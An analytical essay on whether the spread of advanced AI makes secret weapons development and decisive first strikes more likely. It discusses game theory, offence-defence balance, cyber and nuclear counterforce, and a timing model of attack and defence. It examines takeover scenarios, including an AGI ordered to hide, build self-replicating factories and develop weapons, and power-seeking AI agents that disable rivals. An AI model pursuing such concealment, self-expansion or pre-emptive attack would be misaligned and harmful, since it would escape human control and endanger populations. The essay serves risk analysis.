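# Secret weapons development with advanced AI, and whether the spread of AI makes it more dangerous

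## The argument and its premises

In one scenario studied in AI safety and international security, someone who controls a very capable AI system uses it to secretly design and build a new weapon, then attacks before rivals have a defence. Some writers treat this scenario as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, since each additional owner could try it. This spread is usually called AI proliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. The term means growth in the number of actors who control AI able to do advanced research, including weapons research.

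Most of this literature concerns AI systems more advanced than those in use today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. One possible route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly.

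As of December 2026, the leading laboratories hold stronger models than they release. On 5 December, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). AI also does a growing share of AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how much coding agents, programs that carry out long programming tasks by themselves, speed up its own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. Outsiders have to judge the most advanced AI from released models and from what the companies choose to disclose.

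### Herd's version

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) starts by supposing that someone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Herd argues that the remaining danger would depend on who gives AGI its orders. Herd expects AGI to follow orders rather than serve humanity's good, partly because an obedient system looks easier to build and partly because the people who run AGI projects like power.

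The first developers could use their AGI to prevent anyone else from building one, which this literature calls a "pivotal act". Herd doubts that they will. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI would have to work by conventional means, sabotaging rival projects through software and then monitoring the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve. So AGI spreads, along with AI's ability to improve itself. Eventually someone orders their AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories (underground or away from Earth if necessary), use them to become more intelligent, and develop weapons until one works. Herd writes that "the first one to pull the stops probably wins" and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players.

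Two days after posting, Herd added that the danger seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one. Herd also thought the world could survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that if the first attack wins, the attacker has stopped everyone else, so a pivotal act was feasible all along. But if a pivotal act is too hard, a first attack isn't decisive, because new rivals can appear afterwards. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that developers may put it off until it has become bloodier. This answer is better than it looks, because the deaths deter only holders who care about them. However, the argument then requires an attack hard enough to put off the first developers and easy enough for a later one to carry out,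 and Herd doesn't estimate how wide that range is.

Other writers reach similar conclusions with less emphasis on secrecy. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected statements by company heads and researchers and grouped some of them as the "dominance doctrine". On this view, a small lead in AI widens by itself once AI does the research. The leader uses it to develop new weapons, which bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and to keep doing so. The weapons they list include bioweapons, drone swarms and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. The leader would not need secrecy, since it would win even if everybody were watching. Secrecy matters more in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that AGI development takes place inside commercial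 clouds, that rivals can hardly monitor it, and that the first to deploy AGI weapons may gain an irreversible advantage, creating a "digital first-strike incentive". Herd adds that the number of players is growing.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for betraying a player who cooperates, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both betray, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. For two holders of advanced AI, with 4 as the best outcome and 1 as the worst, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

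| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by attacking. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

The argument depends entirely on the ranking of outcomes, and the 4 is open to dispute. It assumes that a holder of AI would rather defeat the rest of the world than share in a peaceful and very rich one. That may be true of a ruler bent on permanent control. For players who prefer shared peace to victory, the 3s and 4s change places and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by holding back if the other does, and the only reason to attack is fear that the other side will. Another commenter on Herd's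 essay observed that every player would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed adviser would warn against treating the situation as winner-take-all if that led to disaster. Such advice could persuade players in a stag hunt to hold back, but it would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each player individually does better by attacking.

When the game is repeated, a player can answer an attack in a later round. Suppose that after each round there is a chance p of another (the "shadow of the future"), and that each player holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. If the numbers in the table are amounts and not just ranks, holding back earns 3 in every round, an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Attacking earns 4 once and 2 in each later round, an expected total of 4 + 2p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good whenever p is one half or more, so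 selfish players who expect to keep meeting can avoid attacking each other. In theory, this fails if the players know in advance which round is the last. Both attack in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore that logic until the final few rounds.

Herd's game has one round because a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate, which sets p to zero in the calculation. If an attack cripples rivals but leaves them armed, p stays above zero and the case for striking first is weaker. The single round therefore follows from the assumption that the weapon is decisive, so citing it as further evidence for striking first would be circular.

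The prisoner's dilemma also fits less well when there are many players. In the standard many-player version, where people contribute to a common good, each defector makes the others a little worse off. In Herd's scenario, a single attacker can ruin everyone who held back, and among several attackers only the earliest wins, so the situation is as much a race as a dilemma. How fast each player needs to move depends on how close the others are to being able to attack, which secrecy conceals.

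### Six premises

Without the game theory, the argument comes to this:

1. Some weapon favours the attacker.
2. Secrecy keeps the defence from being ready.
3. AI can develop such a weapon quickly.
4. The work can stay hidden until the weapon is ready.
5. Someone has reason to use the weapon, or rivals who fear it have reason to strike first.
6. Each new holder of advanced AI adds to the danger.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims about weapons, defences, research and detection. Historical and experimental evidence bears on them directly, although the chance of staying hidden also depends on how hard rivals decide to look. Premises 5 and 6 are claims about strategy, and their truth depends on what the holders want, what they believe about each other, and how each responds to the others.

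The four factual premises must all be true of the same weapon. Malicious software may be quick to write and easy to hide but not decisive, while a missile shield that cancels a rival's nuclear deterrent might be decisive but impossible to build unseen. However, the attacker chooses which weapon to develop, so one suitable weapon is enough. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, therefore requires only one avenue of attack that favours either offence or the more intelligent side and that an attacker can develop cheaply or quietly.

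Sceptics dispute different premises. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If so, premise 1 fails for the weapons that would matter most between nuclear powers. Others hold that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, which counts against premise 4. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They argue that very advanced AI might overpower a rival with today's systems but give no decisive edge over a rival one step behind, particularly if military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons. Similarly, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a first developer gains a decisive military advantage if superintelligence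 shifts power suddenly, as nuclear weapons did, but not necessarily if it spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

The second half of Premise 5 can be true even if the first four premises are false, because rivals need only believe that a hidden weapon is coming. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear crises, where even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to launch their own weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear falling behind in AI to consider sabotage and even missile strikes. Showing that secret AI weapons are infeasible would therefore remove only part of the danger, unless it also persuaded the governments concerned.

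In its simplest form, premise 6 says that if each of N holders has the same independent chance q of launching such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, nine holders (the number of nuclear-armed states) give a risk of about 9% a year, and a hundred give 63%. The calculation assumes that q stays constant as N grows, but holders could lower q by watching one another or threatening joint retaliation, or raise it by frightening one another.

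### Who holds the AI, and who hides the weapon

"Proliferation" in this debate can mean that more states have frontier AI, that more companies have it, or that anyone can obtain open or stolen models. All holders count the same in the arithmetic, but these groups differ greatly. States are few, and outsiders can roughly count them. They also have territory and armed forces that a rival can threaten in return. Herd's guarded optimism about a small number of holders applies to governments.

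The number of companies with frontier AI can rise while the number of states with it stays the same, because several companies can work in one country. The cryptographic findings are a real case of companies holding secret knowledge that would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, while urging a faster move to newer standards that do not share the flaws. The two companies made their discoveries separately, within months of each other. This is some evidence that such a discovery does not stay with one company for long, although the joint statement leaves open whether both found the same weaknesses.

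No one can know how many people hold a model once it has been published or stolen. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the risks of spreading capable models, many of the skills that make a model valuable also apply to weapons, so a model that helps medical researchers study dangerous pathogens could help someone else make them. Once someone steals, sells or publishes the model, anyone who can get a copy has those skills. But an AI would need a great deal of computing power to improve itself at Herd's exponential pace, and a copy of the model doesn't provide that. Open and stolen models therefore matter more for weapons that a modest AI could help build than for a private intelligence explosion.

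A secret programme is weapons development whose existence, progress or results are hidden from those it could threaten. States and companies would have different advantages and difficulties in running one. A state can classify the research, guard the sites, manufacture at scale and deliver the weapon with forces it already has, but foreign intelligence services are always looking for such work. A company may have better models and more chips than most governments, but it has to deceive its own staff, its suppliers and a home government that can search or seize its premises. It also has no army, so a software attack would suit it better than an arsenal.

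A small group has the fewest people who might talk and no large site for a satellite to photograph, and it is hard to threaten retaliation against people nobody can find. But the group also lacks factories and materials, so it is limited to cheap weapons such as a pathogen or malicious software. These could kill a great many people without giving the group control of anything afterwards. A state wins by disarming every rival, while "winning" for a small group may only mean doing harm that nobody can stop. It is easy to conflate the two cases and imagine an attacker as hidden as the group and as powerful as the state. Herd connects them through the self-replicating factories, which would let a small actor grow into a large one while still in hiding. Any holder much weaker than a state would need that growth to bid for world control.

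## What an offensive advantage is and when it is decisive

Premise 1, that some weapon favours the attacker, comes from offence-defence theory in international relations. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked.

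Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, kept only the question about money. They defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1 and favours the defender. This figure only makes sense for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*), so the balance for invading France is different from the balance for breaking into a bank's computers. AI doesn't have a single balance either, because the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics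 From Artificial Intelligence*).

### Four kinds of advantage

Scenarios about AI weapons tend to conflate four things that can each exist without the others: attacks that are cheaper than defences, a reward for striking first, a lead in technology, and a decisive strategic advantage.

Nuclear missiles make attack cheaper than defence, but they don't always reward striking first. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, however much it spends, yet if both sides keep their missiles on submarines or in hardened silos, the side that fires first gains nothing, because the other can still retaliate. Bombers parked in the open can reward striking first even if good air defences would make a long bombing campaign ruinously expensive, because the side that attacks first can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground.

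A lead in technology may not bring victory or control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, pointed out that the United States was technologically far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. A state can also have a decisive strategic advantage when attack costs more than defence. If it had ten times the resources of all its rivals together, it could overwhelm them even if it had to spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence.

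Herd's one-shot game requires a decisive strategic advantage, and evidence that AI makes some attacks cheaper is far from enough to establish one. Cheaper attacks can still be dangerous. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But the danger may not rise steadily as conquest gets easier. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and they fare worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because keeping the peace then takes large arsenals and any wars are large. When offence has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and cheap. This is reassuring only if the loser can live with the outcome, which is not guaranteed in Herd's scenario.

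### Choosing the avenue of attack

Eli Tyre's conditions cover avenues of attack that favour the more intelligent side, as well as those that favour offence. Tyre imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one 50% smarter than the other, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to match the smarter one. If it would need many, a small lead in intelligence outweighs a large stockpile.

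Nuclear weapons show why cost and secrecy matter too. They strongly favour offence, but building them requires scarce uranium and a complicated industry, so governments have been able to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Tyre writes that if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, there would be very little hope of controlling nuclear weapons.

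Tyre expects the conditions to hold because the attacker can choose any avenue of attack, while the defender has to guard them all. The avenue that most favours the attacker therefore determines the overall balance between attack and defence. Tyre adds that even if every avenue favoured defence today, the next generation of research AI would open new ones, perhaps within months. Corsi and colleagues give a more practical reason to expect attackers to do well, which is that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defence.

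A reader of Tyre's essay objected that, on this reasoning, Russia should have crushed Ukraine, since it could choose among many ways to attack. Tyre adds that an advantage in one kind of warfare seldom decides a war. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that such advantages fade because whatever gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting.

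One of Tyre's two tentative replies is that aggressors usually want to take what their victims have, which restricts how they fight. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine, but its aim is conquest. This reply is sound, but it limits the selection argument. An attacker who wants to govern can use only the avenues that leave something to govern, and must then hold on to it, while one who wants only to destroy can use any avenue. The selection argument is therefore strongest for a small group bent on mass killing and weaker for a state seeking control.

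Tyre's other reply is that people remember evenly matched wars because lopsided ones end quickly or never start. That may be partly true, but it is hard to test, and the record includes quick victories. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 is the obvious example. Weisiger describes it as a gamble, because the French and British commanders could have cut off and encircled the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. An attacker picks the approach it believes is best before it can know whether it is. A more intelligent planner would choose better gambles, but they could still fail.

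The selection argument also leaves out protections that work whatever the weapon is. A state that has dispersed its forces, hardened its networks and kept the ability to retaliate does not need to guess which attack is coming. How strong these general defences must be depends partly on how much each side can do along a given avenue of attack.

### When both sides invest more

The balance can change without any new invention, simply because both sides do more of what they already do. AI makes this likely, since running another copy of a program costs little. Garfinkel and Dafoe work through the search for software flaws. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, with each side searching at random. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

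A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later, more searching helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain that it hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

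The averages understate the attacker's advantage. If a single zero-day is enough to get in, and attacker and defender have each found eight of the ten flaws, the attacker fails only if both sides missed the same two, which has a 1 in 45 chance. The defender wins in this model only when the search is nearly complete. The table also assumes equal effort. An attacker whose secret AI finds eight flaws while the defender still finds only one would expect to hold 7.2 zero-days, nearly three times the most it could expect from an even contest.

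In the model, the two sides find flaws independently and no new flaws appear. The defender does better than this if different AI tools tend to find the same flaws. If programmers, or AI systems writing code, add flaws faster than the defender can remove them, the defender never reaches the bottom of the table.

The same pattern appears in a model of invasion. The front has ten points, and one unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at any one of them. An attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units get through. If each has two or three, 1.2 units get through. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

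Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably an exception, because interceptors sometimes miss and a defender can't saturate the sky with them. If the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow in the same proportion, more missiles get through. Drone swarms may or may not be an exception. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to saturate the air around a target.

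### Cyber conflict

Finding flaws is one part of a cyberattack. For *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University went through the literature and collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours offence:

| For the defender | For the attacker |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the networks | One success is enough |
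| They can build in backups and manual controls | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| They can watch their own systems | They choose when to strike |
| They can add computing power on the spot | They choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders must keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
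| Attacks risk escalation | Defences have systematic weaknesses, which recur |
| Attacks are mostly illegitimate | Defences have systemic weaknesses, which affect the whole |

Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these and weaken others, and does not reach an overall verdict. Time is one example. A serious intrusion goes through many stages and can take months, which may partly explain why Russian cyberattacks did little in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI cut the preparation to days, a government could plan a cyberattack to accompany an invasion it had only just decided on, even if defenders had sped up more than attackers. On the other hand, most hospitals and water utilities lack the expert security teams that large companies have, so widely available expert AI would help these weaker targets most.

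It also matters whether a better AI finds every method of attack that a worse one finds. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI finds and blocks a million methods, facing an attacker whose weaker AI has found only a thousand. The attacker can get in if even one of the thousand is missing from the million. Otherwise, the attacker needs an AI at least as good as the defender's.

In testimony that accompanies RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre raised the possibility of a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI exploits vulnerabilities so well that whoever has it first gains a major advantage. Weisiger doubts that such a strike would leave an enemy defenceless. No cyberattack so far has disabled a whole society, although Russia had strong reasons to try, and AI has no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer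 from other networks. Human hackers carried out those past attacks, so they are weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could do. The air gap is a better argument, but it protects only systems that are disconnected. Lohn warns that AI could also make it harder to fall back on human control, as when a car has no steering wheel for the driver to use.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A country could win every battle with a new weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because a nuclear-armed loser could destroy the winner's cities. James Fearon argues this in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country as small and poor as North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now the United States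 has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but still can't safely invade it. Fearon argues that this would remain true even if AI made the American economy several times larger.

Such a state's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In the same interview, Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani described three ways to take it away: destroy the weapons, cut the communications through which leaders order their use, or stop the missiles in flight. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike practical, but that a decisive strategic advantage would require disabling every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

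Submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint traces that people miss, but only where sensors are in place, and the other side can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. An attacker that misses one submarine may leave the other side with as many as 200 warheads.

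Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. States already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review, and they have pictures of many of the launchers from military parades. AI is well suited to sorting through such data and could greatly reduce the area to search. The launchers' owners can respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks.

Command networks may be easier to attack than either, since software can reach systems that bombs can't. But Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side restored contact.

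Missile defence has the scaling problem described above. In the formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe give for a ship under attack, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of incoming missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile which gets past them hits. Suppose P is 90% and every missile that gets past the interceptors hits. With 200 interceptors against 100 missiles, one missile gets through on average. With 2,000 against 1,000, ten do. For nuclear weapons this is stabilising, because the missiles that get through belong to the side that is retaliating.

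If a first strike destroys 90 of the 100 missiles, the same 200 interceptors can fire 20 times at each of the remaining ten, and by the formula almost none get through. An imperfect strike and an imperfect defense could therefore stop nearly all the missiles together, though neither could alone, which makes the combination more worrying than either part. But the formula treats each miss as independent, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other nineteen.

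### Certainty without a test

To destroy every weapon, an attacker needs near-certain success against each one, because the chances multiply. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, its chance of destroying all of them is about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. Real failures would not be independent, which could help or hurt the attacker. For example, one mistaken assumption about decoys could make the whole operation fail.

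The attacker could rehearse parts of the attack by following a rival's submarines for months without firing and comparing its tracks with the boats seen leaving port. It could not rehearse destroying every target at once while the enemy is trying to survive. Fearon points out that a simulation of such an attack depends on assumptions that can't be checked against real data, so even a very capable AI would have trouble showing that its estimate was right. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, suspects that no computer could combine all the sensor data. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, since relying on that report to attack would mean risking the country's cities.

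This is a strong argument against a deliberate attack by a cautious government, but it is weaker in a crisis, because a government that believes it is about to be attacked anyway may accept much worse odds. Fearon regards mutual fear in a crisis as more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned first strike.

### Countermeasures and the speed of AI

Fearon's central argument is that the target of such a strike would take countermeasures. A state worried about its submarines could keep some in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. It could send codes on paper and isolate its command systems more strictly. If missile defences became very good, it could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into the rival's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs. Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. Many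 of these measures need no advanced AI. Fearon also seems to doubt that an AGI could detect every smuggling attempt ("That would really be something").

The countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could be stolen or set off by mistake, and missiles that need no contact after launch can't be called back. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could mean a costly and risky arms race, but he claims the attacker would still be unable to carry out a disarming strike.

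Others expect AI to upset the balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could "rupture the balance of power" and make war between great powers more likely. A Lawfare podcast episode about the paper opens with the example of a new anti-ballistic missile system that ends mutual assured destruction. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Superintelligence Strategy* as arguing that the prospect of one state's dominance is an intolerable threat that calls for a new security regime. The regime *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relies on threats of sabotage. The OpenAI paper describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) as examining how rapid AI progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage.

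The best argument on this side is about speed. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, before the last of the twelve submarines in the US Navy's planned Columbia class had made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster research would also help those who design quieter submarines and better decoys. Still, the example shows how a deterrent could become outdated even though Fearon's countermeasures exist, because a navy can't replace its submarines every time detection improves.

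Winter-Levy accepts that this could open "windows of vulnerability", periods when AI gives one state a new ability before others have adapted. How dangerous they are depends a good deal on whether the other side can see them coming. Filling an ocean with sensors or building a continental missile shield takes years and is hard to hide, but better analysis of images that a state already collects might leave no outward sign. Mobile launchers therefore look more exposed to a secret AI advance than submarines do. A country that relied mainly on launchers could lose much of its deterrent without knowing it, though an attacker would still have trouble being certain that a strike would succeed.

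Fearon makes the stronger case, that a well-prepared nuclear power cannot be reliably disarmed, though the other side is right that being well prepared may become harder. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a holder of advanced AI could come to dominate many of them without being able to disarm a nuclear power. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter an attacker who releases a pathogen that can't be traced back to them. Fearon's greatest worry about AGI is of this kind, that it would put biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups.

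## How secrecy costs the defender time

The offence-defence balance compares the costs of attack and defence, while premise 2, that secrecy keeps the defence from being ready, is about time. Even a cheap and effective defence fails if the defender finishes it a week after the attack.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, model this kind of race in *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI or to several, and the actors in their model are AI agents that seek power for themselves, with no humans giving orders. An attack, in their sense, permanently disables any rival that has not completed a defence. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

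- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Start the clock when the first AI's takeoff begins. The earliest it can attack is TT + AT. The second AI starts LT later, goes through its own takeoff and then builds its defence, so it is safe from LT + TT + DT onwards. The attacker wins if

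TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

TT appears on both sides, and subtracting it leaves

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff, so a longer one delays the attack and the defence equally. It would not cancel if one side's takeoff were longer than the other's. Nick Bostrom, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, thought that the shape of takeoff also matters. Suppose an AI needs nine months before its progress becomes rapid and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the rapid phase. This makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, because a finished defence stops any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff could matter again if success depended on relative strength.

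The defender survives only if the lag and the defence time together are shorter than the attack time. If either alone is longer than the attack time, the attacker wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of an observer who expects the lag to last months but attacks and defences to take days. With their illustrative probabilities, that observer should put the attacker's chance of winning at 92% or more.

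They think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, mainly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers do better when both sides invest little. But that evidence is about cost, which is a poor guide to time. A software company may write a patch in a day while its customers take months to install it. The attackers' advantage can also reverse as both sides invest more, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws.

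The basic model makes strong assumptions: there are only two AIs, the one ahead can only attack and the one behind can only defend, each acts as soon as it can, and both know which is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax all of these later in the paper but keep four others: a completed defence always works and an incomplete one never does, there is only one round, neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do, and the two cannot bargain their way out of a conflict.

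### Letting the AIs choose

An AI that weighs its options attacks only if the gamble is worth taking. If p is its estimate of the chance of winning and U is the value it puts on each outcome, it attacks when

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(fail) > U(no attack)

Suppose winning is worth 100, leaving the rival alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 0. The AI attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If the rival would punish a failed attack so severely that failure is worth −100, the AI needs a chance above 80%. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of winning is enough. The defender's choice is easier because, in the model, the defender loses little by building a defence and going without one can be fatal. It therefore builds one if there is any chance of finishing in time.

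Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let either AI attack or defend, and conclude that this changes little. The laggard can defeat a leader that is building a defence only if AT + LT < DT, and the leader may strike while the laggard prepares. The leader still tends to attack, because the paper values a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence, given that the rival survives as an enemy in both cases. This valuation is implausible for nuclear-armed states, since a failed attack on one could bring nuclear retaliation.

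Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. If an AI knows the gap is six months but gives itself only even odds of being the leader, it has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear one from the other side. Defending therefore becomes more attractive. Adding more AIs also favors defending, since an attacker then has to beat all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend limiting what each AI knows about its rivals' capabilities.

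The attacker's doubts prevent attacks, but a secret weapons programme mainly keeps the victim ignorant, so this recommendation gives little reason to think such secrecy is stabilising. The recommendation also depends on the assumption that the AIs can't bargain. As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, political scientists often find that rivals who know each other's strength can avoid war by striking a deal.

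### From AI agents to states

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model would suit a war between AI and humanity, because humans have no takeoff or lag in the model's sense. The idea that one attack can destroy an opponent, or that one defence can stop all later attacks, also comes from cybersecurity, and they expect a war between AI and humanity to look more conventional.

States that use AI are an intermediate case. A state's lag is the time it needs to match the AI or weapons research its rival already has. Theft could keep this lag short. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers can't protect their models from very well-resourced thieves, competitors can always catch up by stealing them, provided they have the skill to use and improve what they steal. Attack time and defence time have to include manufacturing, deployment and political decisions as well as research.

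The model's least realistic assumption for states is that the outcome is all-or-nothing. A country with half of its air defences in place is better off than a country with none, and most attacks leave the victim able to fight on. The model is therefore more useful for working out which side will be ready first than for predicting what happens afterwards.

### Adding a detection delay

So far secrecy plays no part, because the defender starts work as soon as it is able to, whether or not it has seen a threat. Real defenders often have to learn of a threat first. The extension that follows is not in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper. It adds a detection delay (DD), the time between the start of a secret programme and the moment a rival learns enough to begin a defence. The attacker now wins if

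AT < DD + LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare (AT), a defence takes 20 (DT), and the defender is 5 days behind (LT). If nothing is secret, the defence is ready on day 25, five days before the attack. If the attacker hides its work for the first 10 days, the defence is ready on day 35 and the attack succeeds, although the weapon and the defence are the same. The longest delay from secrecy that still leaves time for the defence is AT − LT − DT, which is five days here.

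Adding the terms assumes that the defender starts to make up its lag only when it learns of the programme. A defender that was already catching up for other reasons would make up the five days while the programme was hidden. It would begin its defence on day 10 and finish on day 30, the same day as the attack. The sum can therefore overstate the advantage of secrecy between rivals that are already racing.

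Neither side would know these times exactly. If the attack time and the defence time each have a standard deviation of 5 days, and the errors are normal and independent, the detection delay raises the attacker's chance of being ready first from about 24% to about 76%.

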